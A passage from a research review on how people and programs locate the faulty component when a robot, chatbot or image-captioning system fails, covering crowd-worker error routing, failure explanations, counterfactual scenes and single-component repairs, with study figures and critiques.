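People can also judge each action directly. For *FLORA*, a set of models for labelling robot recordings, Leng, Man and colleagues (2026) had annotators list the actions in each recording, with start and end times, and rate how well the robot performed each one. If an action was suboptimal or a failure, the annotator also described what was visibly wrong. This takes more work than giving one label per episode, but a non-expert could probably do it.

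Leng and colleagues trained a model on these ratings to label every half-second of new recordings as normal, suboptimal or a failure. For most of its labels, the model also uses what happens next in the recording, so it can detect a mistake that only becomes visible later. A mistake should still count against the robot if it later recovers, for example by picking up a part it dropped.

In a test on 4,861 moments that people had labelled in 40 recordings of two-armed robots, the model found 53.3% of the failures, while none of the ten general-purpose models found more than 11.7%. GPT-6 Astra found none, mostly because it was too lenient. It was nearly as good as the first model at finding actions that were suboptimal or worse, but in one case it described a part falling onto the table and still called the action suboptimal rather than a failure.

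The model also labelled about 11% of normal moments as failures. Because the test contained 3,942 normal moments and only 300 failures, the model wrongly labelled about 430 normal moments as failures and correctly labelled about 160 failures, so at most 27% of its failure labels were correct. A policy trained to avoid the labelled actions would avoid many good ones. Until someone shows that a robot can learn well from these labels directly, they are more suitable for choosing which recordings a person should check. Leng and colleagues report how accurate the labels are, but not how well a policy trained on them performs.

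The model also gives a short reason for each stretch it marks as suboptimal or a failure. In one recording of a toy-car assembly, the reason was "the left hand has a poor grasp on the toy car". This narrows the problem from a whole episode to a few seconds and one hand, but it doesn't identify the faulty component.

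## Crowd workers who sent errors to the right module without knowing the design

A direct way to find the faulty component is to ask the person who saw the failure a few more questions that she can answer without knowing how the robot works. Sun and colleagues did this with online workers who typed commands to a simulated robot. After each command, the worker said whether the robot had done the task, whether it had understood the command, and whether it had perceived the right objects. Her answers determined which module learned from the failure.

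### A robot in a world of blocks

The robot and the worker share a three-dimensional world of coloured blocks, which the worker sees in her web browser. Both can place and destroy blocks. The robot uses Droidlet, a platform of interchangeable modules that Pratik, Chintala and colleagues (2021) describe in *droidlet*.

If the worker types "dig a moat around the fort", a neural network called the parser turns the command into a short program. The program gives the action as "dig", the thing to dig as the third word of the command ("moat"), and the place as "around" the object named by the sixth word ("fort"). It does not contain the fort's position.

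The vision module, another neural network, finds the fort. It uses the description and the blocks in the scene to calculate the probability that each block belongs to the object described. Blocks above 80% count as part of the fort. The robot's memory stores the positions of objects, and a program called the interpreter searches it for details that the parser did not specify. Scripted actions then make the robot walk and dig. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, only the parser and the vision module learned, while the interpreter and the actions followed rules written by programmers.

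### One failure, from complaint to new parser

Suppose the parser reads "around" as "left", so the robot digs a trench beside the fort. The failure then goes through these steps:

1. The worker answers that the robot did not carry out the command correctly.
2. The interface shows her a report of how the parser read the command and asks whether the robot understood it. She answers no.
3. The computer stores the command and the parser's reading as a language error, and sends them to a second group of workers. Each of them answers between one and three small questions that settle one part of the correct program, such as where to dig.
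4. The corrected program joins the training data. The parser retrains, and the new version replaces the old one before the next workers arrive.

If the worker had answered yes at step 2, a failure to perceive the fort would have gone to a different group of workers, who mark the blocks that make up the object. The whole loop, including hiring the workers, ran automatically. It also needs no backpropagation between modules, because each module gets its own corrected examples.

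### How often the workers were right

The counts for the parser were as follows:

| Stage | Commands |
|---|---|
| All commands | 22,685 |
| Distinct commands within the robot's abilities | 18,163 |
| Marked as failures | 7,461 |
| Marked as language errors | 2,559 |
| Marked as language errors, and labelled before retraining | 2,403 |
| Real errors among those labelled | 2,138 |
| All known language errors, marked or not | 4,944 |

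An error counts as real if the program written by the second group differs from the parser's. When the workers marked a language error, they were right 89% of the time (*precision*, 2,138 / 2,403), but they marked only 43% of the real language errors (*recall*, 2,138 / 4,944).

The precision is good even allowing for how common language errors were. Going by the known errors, a person who marked commands at random would be right about 27% of the time (4,944 / 18,163). A person who recognised failures but guessed at the cause would be right at most 66% of the time (4,944 / 7,461), even if every known language error led to a marked failure. The workers evidently distinguished language errors from other failures.

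The 43% recall is harder to interpret. Workers may have been unable to see some of the 2,806 errors they missed. If the parser ignores "red" in "destroy the red cube" and there is only one cube, the robot does the right thing, yet the parse still counts as wrong. But the 4,944 known errors include only commands that somebody labelled. The second group did not label everything in the early rounds, so the count probably leaves out some errors that workers did not mark, and the true recall may be below 43%.

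The counts also don't show which question the workers answered wrongly when they missed the errors. They may have marked the command as a success, in which case they need a clearer view of what the robot did. Or they may have marked it as a failure but answered that the robot had understood, in which case they need a clearer report of how the parser interpreted the command.

### What missed errors do to the training data

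The 265 false alarms cost some money but did little harm. In a false alarm, the parser's program is already correct, so the second group writes a matching program and the parser gets one more correct example.

Missed errors are more serious because they are unlikely to be a random sample. A parser that ignores colours will usually still produce the right behaviour, so workers will mark few of these errors and the training data will contain few corrections for them. The parser would then improve mainly on conspicuous mistakes. *Proactive for Uncertainty* (2026) found a similar problem in a spoken dialogue system that diagnoses its own recognition errors and asks the user to clarify. On one set of recordings, the word error rate fell by 8.75 points where the diagnosis was correct, but by only 0.04 points where the system missed the error and so never asked for clarification.

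In their early runs, Sun and colleagues added only the commands that the parser had got wrong, which caused another problem that they call "feedback effects". For example, if the parser is good at building commands and bad at digging commands, the new examples will be mostly about digging. A parser trained on them may start to mistake building for digging, and the next batch of failures will then shift it back towards building.

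They therefore retrained the parser on all the distinct commands, including those it had understood. This also recovers the errors that workers miss, but it requires about seven times as many labels as the marked errors alone. It weakens the evidence for routing too, because once the second group labelled every command, the first group's answers no longer determined what the parser learned from. Sun and colleagues still measured the accuracy of those answers because they expected to need routing when more modules were learning.

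Routing could still save a lot of labelling. If the second group had labelled 2,403 commands at random, about 650 would have contained a known language error, compared with 2,138 among the commands that workers had marked. A sensible compromise might be to label the marked commands and a random sample of the others. The sample would reveal errors workers miss and keep the training data closer to what people ask for. Sun and colleagues leave balancing labelling costs against stability to future work.

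### Whether the modules improved

The counts in the table also appear in *Continual Learning in a Modular Embodied Agent via End-to-End Interaction* (Sun, Carlson and colleagues, 2022), which covers the first ten rounds. The robot kept its original parser for the first five rounds while the data accumulated, then used each retrained parser during the next five. Training on the new commands steadily improved the parser's accuracy, measured by exact matches with the correct program, on test commands from all the rounds.

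Sun and colleagues began collecting vision errors in round 11. Over 12 rounds, workers marked 695 errors, and the second group successfully labelled 469 of them. This is a modest addition to the vision module's original 1,538 examples, but in those a computer had placed simple shapes, such as spheres and pyramids, in an otherwise empty world. The new examples came from a world where people could build whatever they liked. The vision module also improved steadily, and here the marks did determine which examples it learned from. However, there are no figures for how accurate those marks were, so the 89% applies only to language.

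Both modules got worse on the original test data, despite having more training examples. The parser's original commands came mostly from people who had imagined what they might ask a robot to do. People watching a robot give different commands, and the parser adapted to those.

The remedy, called *re-biasing*, was to train the updated module again briefly on the original data alone. This kept its performance on the original test close to the starting level but lost some of the improvement on the new commands. For a robot that takes commands from people who can see it, the new commands are probably the better guide, so re-biasing may not be worth the loss. It makes more sense if the old data covers requests that are rare but important.

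### Getting workers to report errors

In Sun and colleagues' first interface, workers could easily forget to mark an error or skip the marking to get on with the task. Four successive changes increased the number of language errors collected per dollar, relative to that interface:

| Change | Tasks completed | Errors per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Original interface | 17 | 1.0 |
| Instructions cut by almost half | 106 | 1.1 |
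| Messages about what the robot was doing, and compulsory questions after each command | 197 | 2.5 |
| A familiar chat window, and a traffic light showing the worker's score | 191 | 3.1 |
| Lower base pay with a bonus for the score | 150 | 3.5 |

The biggest gain came with the compulsory questions, although the status messages were introduced at the same time and may have helped. By the end, each error cost 71% less to collect, and the workers earned more for their time.

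More errors per dollar does not necessarily mean better attribution, because no part of the score depended on whether a worker had blamed the right module. Workers scored higher for giving many commands that differed from one another and from everything earlier workers had typed. Unusual commands are more likely to confuse the parser, so the bonus probably produced more errors as well as better reporting. The effect of each change is also less certain than the overall gain, because workers completed only 17 tasks with the original interface and the changes were tested one after another rather than in parallel.

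Sun and colleagues also selected the workers, using screening questions at the start and excluding those who repeatedly performed poorly. The remaining workers knew nothing about the robot's design, but they were more attentive than a typical owner might be when tired.

### Who assigned the credit

Sun and colleagues say that their workers could "assign credit to module errors", which is true in that the workers' answers sent many failures to the right module. But the designers had made this much easier by deciding which modules might be at fault, writing a question for each, and showing the workers how the parser had read the command. A worker who typed "around" and saw "left" in the report could find the error by comparing two pieces of text, without having to infer a cause from the robot's behaviour.

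The owner in the earlier example did something similar when she noticed whether the robot's hand went to the right mug. In both cases, a non-expert checks an intermediate result, which is easier than working backwards from the outcome. A robot's explanation can also make such a result visible. The method should therefore extend to any module whose output people can understand, such as an object finder that highlights what it found. It is less suitable for a controller that outputs motor torques. Sun and colleagues did not test how much workers can infer from behaviour alone, which would be possible by hiding the parser's report from half of them.

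Some failures have two causes. Suppose the parser copies "moat" where it should have copied "fort", and the vision module would not have recognised the fort anyway. The robot searches for a moat and finds none. A worker who reads the report marks a language error, and the vision fault stays hidden until the parser improves and somebody mentions a similar fort. Grasping faults in Robots A and B could be hidden in the same way, because grasping could fail only after perception had succeeded. Repeating the loop can expose such faults one at a time, but the error counts from any one round will understate faults in the later modules.

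Other failures happen in modules that no question covers. Sun and colleagues list failure to retrieve the right information from memory as a possible cause. In Pratik and colleagues' walk-through of the command "go to the chair", the parser produces the right program, and the interpreter looks in memory for an object labelled "chair" and sends the robot to its recorded position. If somebody has moved the chair since the robot last saw it, the robot may go to an empty spot. The worker will agree that the robot understood the command, but may well answer that it did not perceive the chair. The vision labellers would then mark a chair that the vision module could already recognise, and the fault in memory would remain.

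Such cases could be common. In the first ten rounds, workers marked 4,902 failures without blaming language. Even if all 2,806 missed language errors were among them, the other 2,096, or 28% of all marked failures, had no known language error. Some will have been vision errors, which Sun and colleagues were not yet collecting. An extra answer such as "something else went wrong" would have separated the remaining cases from the vision errors, although an engineer would still have to examine them because retraining cannot repair a hand-written script.

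### Choosing the faulty stage of a chatbot

Sun and colleagues did not compare their loop with training on overall judgements alone. Xu, Ung and colleagues (2022) made a similar comparison in *Learning New Skills after Deployment*, using chatbots that search the internet. After each reply, a worker judged whether it was satisfactory and chose from a fixed list of options, which were that the chatbot needed a better search query, should have paid more attention to relevant results, had some other problem, or had no problem. A worker who chose a problem then supplied a better query, picked out the useful result or wrote a better reply. The chatbot continued with this correction, so that one error did not spoil the rest of the conversation, which is a form of component substitution.

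Xu and colleagues trained two chatbots, SeeKeR and BlenderBot 2, on different parts of this feedback, and people judged the new replies. SeeKeR searches, selects information and replies in separate stages, while BlenderBot 2 combines the last two.

| Feedback used in training | Good replies, BlenderBot 2 | Good replies, SeeKeR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2% | 49.3% |
| Corrected final replies | 40.3% | 52.2% |
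| Corrections to individual modules | 42.0% | 56.7% |
| Good or bad only | 37.8% | 55.5% |
| Corrections to modules, plus good or bad | 47.0% | 59.1% |

Corrections to modules therefore worked better than corrections to final replies, particularly in SeeKeR, where each correction could train the stage it referred to. The comparison does not isolate the value of knowing which stage was at fault, because the workers also supplied the missing query or result. Overall judgements of "good" or "bad" did surprisingly well in SeeKeR, and alone came within about one percentage point of the module corrections when used with a training method that steers each word choice away from replies people disliked. Combining these judgements with module corrections gave the best results.

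In BlenderBot 2, poor search queries may also have hidden a weakness in using search results. When the system was trained on module corrections instead of corrected final replies, the share of replies with a poor search query fell from 11.6% to 8.4%, but the share that used the results badly rose from 18.3% to 20.8%. In SeeKeR, both kinds of error became less common.

Xu and colleagues paid their workers, and warn that detailed questions might put off people who are using a chatbot for their own purposes. A household robot's owner may answer one extra question after a failure, but probably won't fill in a questionnaire after every task.

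### Replacing the questions with automatic routing

Some systems need only a sign that the user is dissatisfied, and a program then looks for the cause. In *Predicting Causes of Reformulation in Intelligent Assistants*, Sano, Kaji and Sassano (2017) treated a rephrased request to a voice assistant as that sign. Their program predicts which component caused the rephrasing.

Automatically routing errors to modules can be much less precise than routing by Droidlet's workers. Shukla, Knowles and colleagues (*Adaptive Data Flywheel*, 2025) studied a chatbot for NVIDIA's employees that sends each question to one of seven specialised modules. A language model flagged 140 questions as sent to the wrong module, but only 32 had been, a precision of 23%. The paper reports that the model detected these errors at a rate of 77%, but that is the share of the 140 flagged questions that had gone to the right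 module. Shukla and colleagues repaired the routing and the component that rephrases questions, but faults in these two accounted for only about 8.5% of the 495 replies that employees had marked with a thumbs-down. The other 91.5% were categorised as "other errors".

*TRACE* (Zhao, Misra and Pandey, 2026) used a language model to read the log backwards from a user's complaint and find the earliest step that could explain it. The model found the right step in 72.7% of 60 synthetic conversations. Faults in tools were the hardest to identify, at 66.7%, because a bad database query can come from the tool's description or from faulty instructions that the agent read earlier.

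Droidlet's approach of asking about intermediate results also works when a program answers the questions. *AskALCF* (Jiang, Keceli and colleagues, 2026) describes a help service for supercomputer users. When an answer fails, language models check whether the retrieved passages were sufficient and whether the service's documents contained the necessary information. The failure goes to the retrieval team if the service didn't retrieve information that was in the documents, and to the people who maintain the documents if the information was missing from them. Other checks cover the instructions, the language model and the tools, and a failure that fits none of these is labelled "unknown".

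Across 2,174 exchanges, the share of failures without an identified cause fell from 41.4% to 14.2%. The new attributions could still be wrong, so a comparison with human experts is more informative. After Jiang and colleagues used experts' explanations to revise the rules and instructions, the system agreed with the experts on 123 of 150 exchanges, up from 108. Experts still have to approve each repair before it reaches users.

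## Robots that explain a failure before asking for help

Droidlet's workers could find a language error because they saw how the parser had interpreted the command. When a robot stops in the middle of a kitchen, its owner usually has no such output to check against the command. In *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021) tested whether a one-sentence explanation helps non-experts identify what went wrong and choose a remedy.

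### What a useful explanation includes

A simulated robot had to carry an object, such as a milk carton, from the dining table to the kitchen counter. Each failure had one of six causes. The object could be too far away, too close to other objects, hidden or missing, or the robot could have lost track of its position or have a motor-control fault. Participants watched six failures without an explanation and then twelve more, for which each group got a different kind of explanation. For a hidden object, the explanations were roughly as follows:

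| Contents | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Nothing | None |
| Failed action | The robot could not find the object. |
| Failed action and reason | The robot could not find the object because it is hidden. |
| Previous action and failed action | The robot finished scanning but could not find the object. |
| Previous action, failed action and reason | The robot finished scanning but could not find the object because it is hidden. |

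Das and colleagues recruited 80 online workers and excluded ten who made no mistakes in the first stage, since they were probably not novices. They then measured how much each remaining person's score rose between the stages. Scores for naming the cause of a failure and for choosing a remedy both rose significantly more with explanations that gave the reason for the failure than with no explanation. If the improvements are normally distributed, the test results imply that someone who read the reason would improve more than someone who read no explanation about 80% of the time at naming the cause, and about 75% of the time at choosing the remedy. Explanations that named only the failed action gave about a third of the benefit for naming the cause.

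Das and colleagues also recommend mentioning the previous action, but the evidence for this is weaker. Explanations that mentioned it were significantly better than no explanation, which doesn't show that they were better than explanations without it.

The fullest explanation was especially useful for the two faults inside the robot, which people can't see in the scene. For the other four causes, it helped people identify the problem, but the differences in their choice of remedy were not statistically significant.

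However, the hand-written explanations largely contained the diagnosis. Someone who reads that the object is too far away doesn't need to work out what went wrong. The experiment therefore shows that non-experts can find a remedy once a person or program has correctly diagnosed the failure.

Das and colleagues trained a neural network to write explanations from the robot's records, such as its distance from the object and which action had failed. In an office that was not in the training data, the explanations were right 81.8% of the time on average. The network had trouble distinguishing "too far away" from "too close to other objects", which need different remedies.

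In a second experiment, with 41 people, the network's explanations appeared to work about as well as the hand-written ones. But each group had only 12 to 15 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. Das and colleagues also trained ten networks and chose the one that performed best on the same 12 office simulations they showed to participants, so a robot in a new building would probably give more wrong explanations than these people saw.

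### Showing a scene in which the robot would have succeeded

An end-to-end policy can fail for reasons that are hard to guess, such as the colour of a mug. In *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*, Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues (2023) first asked five people to identify the visual features that mattered for a simulated robot arm's task. None did better than chance. Two included extra features in case they mattered, and three left features out because they didn't imagine how the scene might vary.

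Peng and colleagues therefore show people a *counterfactual*, which is the same scene with something changed so that the robot would have behaved correctly. Their method works like this:

1. The user says that the robot failed and demonstrates the task once.
2. The computer edits features of the scene, such as the mug's colour, and checks what the policy would do. It looks for the smallest number of changes that brings every action within a set distance of the user's action.
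3. The user sees the failure and the counterfactual, and says whether the changed feature should matter.
4. If it shouldn't, the computer makes copies of the demonstration in which that feature varies but the actions stay the same. The policy then trains on the copies.

*A faster way to teach a robot* (Zewe, 2023) quotes Peng's aim: "I want to demonstrate with just one mug." Suppose the robot fails with a brown mug but would have acted correctly with a white one, and its owner answers that colour shouldn't matter. The largest test environment had 81 colours, so her one demonstration can become 81 training examples, or 2,349 if she also accepts any of the 29 shapes.

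The counterfactual also helps locate the fault. If changing the colour corrects the robot's actions, the policy is responding to colour when it shouldn't. A worn finger motor would give a different result. The search compares commands rather than outcomes, so if the policy is already sending the right commands, the computer would find a match without changing anything.

Twenty people, few of whom had worked with machine learning, each judged 12 failures in three simulated environments. They named the cause after seeing the failure alone, and again after seeing the counterfactual. Their second answers were significantly more accurate in all three environments, and the gain was largest in the one with the most colours and shapes. Everyone saw the failure alone first, so having a second try may have helped, but probably not much, since the counterfactual shows the changed feature directly.

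In some tasks, the changed feature mattered to the goal, for example when the robot had to go to the blue object and the counterfactual showed a red one. Participants correctly rejected such changes 79% of the time. The 21% error rate is a concern because the computer would copy each wrong answer into many training examples and teach the robot to ignore something the user had asked for.

More accurate answers also produced better policies, although Peng and colleagues did not train directly on each participant's answers. They varied the correct feature as often as participants had named it, and random features the rest of the time. A program supplied the demonstrations that a real user would have to give.

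The question in step 3 could also mislead an owner who doesn't care what shape her mug is, because the shape affects where the robot's fingers should go. If she answers that shape doesn't matter, the computer may pair her original movements with mugs they don't fit. It would be safer to ask whether the robot should move in exactly the same way.

### Finding what a demonstration left unclear

Sometimes the robot has misunderstood what the person wants. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) studied a robot arm that carries a coffee mug across a table. The arm should keep the mug upright and close to the table, and stay away from a laptop and from people. The robot learns these aims from demonstrations in which a person guides the arm by hand. Someone concentrating on not spilling the coffee may pass the laptop at a very different distance each time. The robot can't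 tell whether she doesn't care about the laptop or was too busy with the mug.

In their model, the probability of a demonstration is proportional to

exp(β₁θ₁φ₁ + β₂θ₂φ₂ + …)

Here φ measures a feature of the movement (such as distance from the laptop), θ is how important that feature is to the person, and β is how much care she took over it. Only the product of β and θ affects the demonstrations, so an unimportant feature looks the same as a neglected one. Similarly, Robots A and B were indistinguishable because the owner saw only the product of two success rates.

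A language model first removes features that people are unlikely to care about, such as distance from a fork. The robot then looks for features that vary unusually widely between demonstrations. It judges what is unusual by comparing the demonstrations with simulations in which the demonstrator either attends to a feature or ignores it. Suppose the observed spread in distance from a laptop is nine times as likely if the person was ignoring the laptop as if she was attending to it. If the two possibilities were equally likely beforehand, there is a 90% chance that she was ignoring it.

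The robot then says it is uncertain how to handle distance from the laptop and asks for more demonstrations. When it learns from the new demonstrations, it uses a high β for the laptop and a low β for everything else. It does the reverse for the original demonstrations.

Merker and colleagues compared three ways of asking 12 people for help with a physical robot:

- **Unguided:** the robot asked for demonstrations without further information.
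- **Rollout:** the robot first performed the movement it had learned.
- **Explanation:** the robot named the feature it was uncertain about.

Each person gave three demonstrations for each of two tasks under all three conditions, for a total of 216. The neglected feature was distance from people in one task and distance from the laptop in the other. Participants knew all four aims from the start and had moderate experience with robots, so they were not typical non-experts.

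With explanations, the quality of the movements that the robot's learned reward favoured rose by 0.021, on a scale where 1 is the gap between the best and worst available movements. It fell by 0.018 in the unguided condition and by 0.016 after rollouts. The differences were statistically significant but small, and they depended on the special values of β. Without those values, quality fell by 0.017 even with explanations. When Merker and colleagues used those values in all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer significant.

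The main benefit of the explanation may therefore be that the robot can safely assume what the person was paying attention to, which it can't in the other conditions. After watching a rollout, participants often misidentified the feature that the robot had misunderstood, even though they knew it was one of four.

Naming one feature also made people less careful about the others. In the task about distance from people, participants' average distances from the laptop were 3.4 times as spread out as in the unguided condition, and the mug's tilt 1.9 times. In the laptop task, the spread in tilt doubled. This is partly because the instructions told participants to focus only on what the robot didn't understand. The low β values limit how much the robot learns from the careless parts of a demonstration. A robot that simply copied the new demonstrations might learn to stay clear of the laptop but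 still spill the coffee.

Even the feature the robot named varied more across demonstrations. Some participants kept the arm as far from the laptop as possible, while others brought it closer to show an acceptable working distance. Both are reasonable responses to a robot that is uncertain about "distance to the laptop", so the robot probably needs to specify the kind of demonstration as well as the feature.

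### One robot with two characters

How a robot presents itself can also change whom people blame. In *Meet My Sidekick!*, Moore, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a wheeled, one-armed robot two voices, called Ping and Pong. In the "split" condition, Ping spoke from the head and appeared to control the head and wheels, while Pong spoke from the wrist and appeared to control the arm and gripper. In the "shared" condition, both spoke from the head and appeared to control the whole robot. A third group met Ping alone. Each group had 12 participants, mostly young adults with some experience of robots.

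In a sorting task, the robot deliberately failed to grasp one block and dropped another off the side of the table. In a joint task, it swept everyone's blocks onto the floor. The participants who met both characters assigned blame as follows:

| | Pong | Both | Ping or neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, split control: most common answer | 8 of 12 | | |
| Sorting, shared control: most common answer | | 8 of 12 | |
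| Joint task, split control | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Joint task, shared control | 3 | 7 | 2 |

The difference was statistically significant for sorting (p = 0.04) but not for the joint task (p = 0.29). The failure in the joint task involved both the wheels and the gripper, so blaming both characters was reasonable even under split control. All 12 people who met Ping alone blamed Ping for both failures.

The robot made the same planned mistakes in every condition, so the differences in blame came from how the robot was presented. Shifting blame this way could be useful if each character corresponds to a real component. But if the gripper misses a block because the head camera misjudged the block's position, a user who hears Pong speaking from the wrist may blame Pong. A system that routes errors by the user's answer would then send a vision failure to the gripper's engineers.

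Moore and colleagues suggest giving failure-prone abilities to a small, specialised character so that people keep trusting the rest of the robot. In their planned analyses, they found no effect of this presentation on trust or perceived competence. They saw signs of an effect only after swapping the answers of four participants who seemed to have confused the two names.

Participants in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) generally considered grasping and planning failures more severe when the robot was unaware of them or didn't correct them. A robot that notices its errors could therefore get better overall ratings than one that makes the same errors without noticing.

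### When the explanation is wrong

Merker and colleagues' robot always named the correct feature during the user study, and Das and colleagues' hand-written explanations always gave the true cause. Outside an experiment, a robot has to explain a failure from its own beliefs, which may have caused it. If its vision software mistakes a bowl for the mug, the robot may report that it couldn't find the mug's handle. The owner might then turn the bowl around, or report a grasping fault.

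In Merker and colleagues' method, a wrong explanation could make the original misunderstanding worse. Suppose the person neglected the laptop, but the robot says they neglected distance from people. The computer then models the original demonstrations as careful about the laptop, so it treats their erratic distances from it as evidence that the laptop is unimportant. The new demonstrations do little to correct this, because the computer gives them a low β for the laptop and the person is now concentrating on distance from people.

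Das and Chernova (2021), in *Semantic-Based Explainable AI*, found evidence that unsuitable explanations can harm people's understanding of robot failures. They asked 90 non-experts why a robot couldn't pick up an object. One group read the kind of explanations Das and colleagues had used earlier, which covered simple problems of position but not properties of the object, such as fragility. When such a property caused the failure, these explanations couldn't name it and worsened people's understanding. Explanations that included the right property helped, and helped more when the computer left out irrelevant details about the scene.

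People may also trust an explanation too readily. *Explainable AI for System Failures* (Das, Banerjee and Chernova, 2020) found in an experiment with 45 people that any explanation, even one that named only the failed action, made participants more confident that they had identified that action. Those explanations were correct, so the confidence was justified, but a wrong explanation might have the same effect.

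*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment without robots in which 200 people predicted a simulated AI's decisions about graphs. Highlighting supposedly marked the part of the graph that the AI had used, and the researchers varied how correct it was. People predicted less accurately when the highlighting was 70% or 55% correct than when it was fully correct, while the result for 85% was inconclusive. Their ratings of their own experience were related to their accuracy only when the highlighting was fully correct. Robot designers therefore can't rely on users to notice that an explanation has misled them.

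Producing a separate explanation for each component may reduce the problem. *HEXAR* (2026) describes a robot that does this. Three of the paper's authors judged the explanations blind and found that they identified the root cause in 97% of cases. The test cases include a robot still plugged into its charger and one whose joystick is overriding its navigation, and software can check for both directly. Mistaking a bowl for a mug is harder to explain, because the vision component's own records also list the bowl as a mug.

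An explanation based on faulty perception can still be useful if it includes the evidence. *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (2023) describes an experiment in which a robot surveyed locations and reported whether they seemed safe. Some versions of the robot had a faulty camera. Some gave only their conclusion, while others added their confidence or sensor readings. People working with the faulty robot tended to make better decisions when its explanations were better. The mug-fetching robot could similarly show its owner a picture with the supposed mug outlined, and she would see that it was a bowl.

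## Repairing one component at a time in an image-captioning system

An owner who sees that the robot has outlined a bowl instead of the mug can usually point to the mug. If the robot tries again with her correction and succeeds, better vision would probably have prevented the failure. Nushi and colleagues applied this method to software that writes captions for photographs. Online workers corrected the output of one component, the rest of the system ran on the correction, and other workers judged the new caption, so nobody had to say which component was at fault.

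### Three components and their repairs

The system writes a caption in three steps:

1. A visual detector lists words that may belong in the caption, each with a confidence score. Its vocabulary has 1,000 words.
2. A language model turns the words into 500 likely sentences. It does not receive the photograph.
3. A reranker compares the sentences with the photograph and picks one.

Workers corrected each component in a different way. For the detector, they looked at the photograph and added or removed objects and activities. For the language model, they read captions without the photograph and marked those that made no sense or were badly written, and the computer then deleted the marked captions. For the reranker, they chose up to three of its ten best captions, and the one with the most votes became the new caption. These repairs changed the components' outputs for particular photographs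 but not the components themselves.

Workers rated the captions from 1 to 5, and a caption counted as satisfactory if most of its raters gave it 4 or 5. Nushi and colleagues deliberately did not tell the raters whether accuracy mattered more than detail, so each rating was an overall judgement.

### What the repairs achieved

The test used 1,000 photographs. The last two columns follow from the results that Nushi and colleagues give separately for photographs with good and bad original captions.

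| Repair | Satisfactory captions | Bad captions that became good | Good captions that became bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | | |
| Detector | 68.0% | 199 | 97 |
| Language model | 59.3% | 39 | 24 |
| Reranker | 73.6% | 190 | 32 |
| All three | 86.9% | 315 | 24 |

Repairing the reranker helped more than repairing the detector, which the system's designers had expected to matter most. Repairing the detector corrected slightly more bad captions, but it helped less overall because it also spoiled three times as many good ones.

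Disagreement between raters must account for some of those losses, but probably not for most of the 16.7% of good captions that the detector repair spoiled. Nushi, Kamar and Horvitz (2018), in *Towards Accountable AI*, found that individual workers agreed with the majority verdict on a caption 84.1% of the time. Yet the reranker repair spoiled only 5.5% of good captions, even though it changed the caption for 76.9% of the photographs.

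The results rank these particular repairs, which is not quite the same as ranking the components. In the reranker repair, people chose the final caption, and other people with similar tastes judged it. A program is unlikely to choose as well. Even people could do little when all ten captions were bad, and only 80.8% of the photographs had a satisfactory caption among the ten.

The language-model repair had the opposite problem. The 59.3% figure probably understates what improving that component could achieve, because workers could delete bad sentences but not write better ones. For one photograph, the word list included "horse" both before and after correction, but none of the language model's sentences described the scene. A better language model might have written one that did.

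The complete set of repairs cost at most $1,850:

- $450 for correcting the detector's words
- $900 for checking the language model's captions
- $250 for choosing among the reranker's captions
- $250 for judging the results

The most expensive repair was thus the least useful, although some of that work could be reused. The faults that workers marked also ruled out 16.1% of the top captions in a collection of 40,504 photographs. For comparison, testing whether a better detector would help usually means building one.

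### A caption that any of three repairs might have fixed

The system captioned a photograph of a teddy bear "A blender sitting on top of a cake," although there was no blender in it. The detector had listed "blender", but only in fifteenth place, with a confidence of 0.57 compared with 0.92 for "teddy". The language model had composed the caption but ranked it 108th. The reranker then moved it to first place, ahead of "A teddy bear in front of a birthday cake."

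Removing "blender" from the list, deleting the senseless captions or choosing the second caption would probably each have prevented the mistake. This is a case of entanglement, because the mistake happened only when the detector supplied a doubtful word and the later components, including the reranker, failed to filter it out.

In *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021) argue that blame is hard to assign here because specifications are lacking. An engineer can check whether each component of tax software produced the right output for its input, but nobody has specified what a language model should do with the word "blender" at a confidence of 0.57. Component substitution avoids this problem because a worker doesn't need a specification to judge which correction improves the caption.

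### Errors that grow after a repair

Another photograph showed a teddy bear, glasses and a keyboard. The original caption was "A teddy bear sitting on top of a computer", although there was no computer. Workers removed "computer" from the word list, and the remaining words received a confidence of 1.0. The new caption was worse because it mentioned a person who wasn't in the photograph.

According to Nushi and colleagues, the language model assigned a low probability to a teddy bear wearing glasses, so it added a person to wear them. The correction had also raised the confidence of "glasses" from 0.63 to 1.0, which may be why the word appeared in the caption. Kästner and colleagues also suggest this, but say the exact cause is hard to establish. Whatever the cause, the caption became less accurate even though the detector's output had improved.

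Correcting activities caused similar problems. A correct verb could lead the language model to write captions such as "A woman holding an office". Correcting activities alone produced 57.1% satisfactory captions, slightly fewer than with no repair. Correcting objects alone produced 69.1%, compared with 68.0% when activities were corrected too.

The difference between 69.1% and 68.0% is only 11 photographs in 1,000 and could be chance. The language ratings are better evidence that activities were the problem. The ratings stayed at 4.51 out of 5 when workers corrected only objects, but fell to 4.43 when workers corrected activities, whether or not they also corrected objects.

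Most of the detector's improvement came from removing words. With removals alone, 66.8% of captions were satisfactory, compared with 58.5% with additions alone. Workers cut the average list of objects from 12.2 words to 5.7. The detector listed a cat for 20% of the photographs, although Nushi and colleagues found that only 3.8% contained one. An engineer improving the detector should therefore start with its false detections.

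Retraining the later components on the improved output doesn't always prevent such setbacks. In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) studied a system that detects cars with a pair of cameras. They reduced the depth estimator's average error from 1.28 to 1.21 and retrained the car detector on the new estimates, but the detector's score still fell from 39.91 to 38.75 out of 100. The new depth estimator was more accurate at short range but less accurate at long range, where most of the cars were.

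The same car detector scored 68.06 with perfect depth measurements. Testing a perfect substitute can therefore show that a component matters a great deal, even when a real improvement to that component makes the system worse. Nushi and colleagues suggest testing imperfect repairs by using only some of the workers' corrections. That would be more realistic, but the remaining mistakes might still differ from those of an improved component.

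Errors can also cancel out. Suppose a robot's vision places every mug a centimetre too far left and its arm reaches a centimetre too far right, so the robot grasps the mug. Correcting only one component makes it miss, and someone who tested only single repairs would conclude that neither component should be changed.

### Sharing credit between repairs

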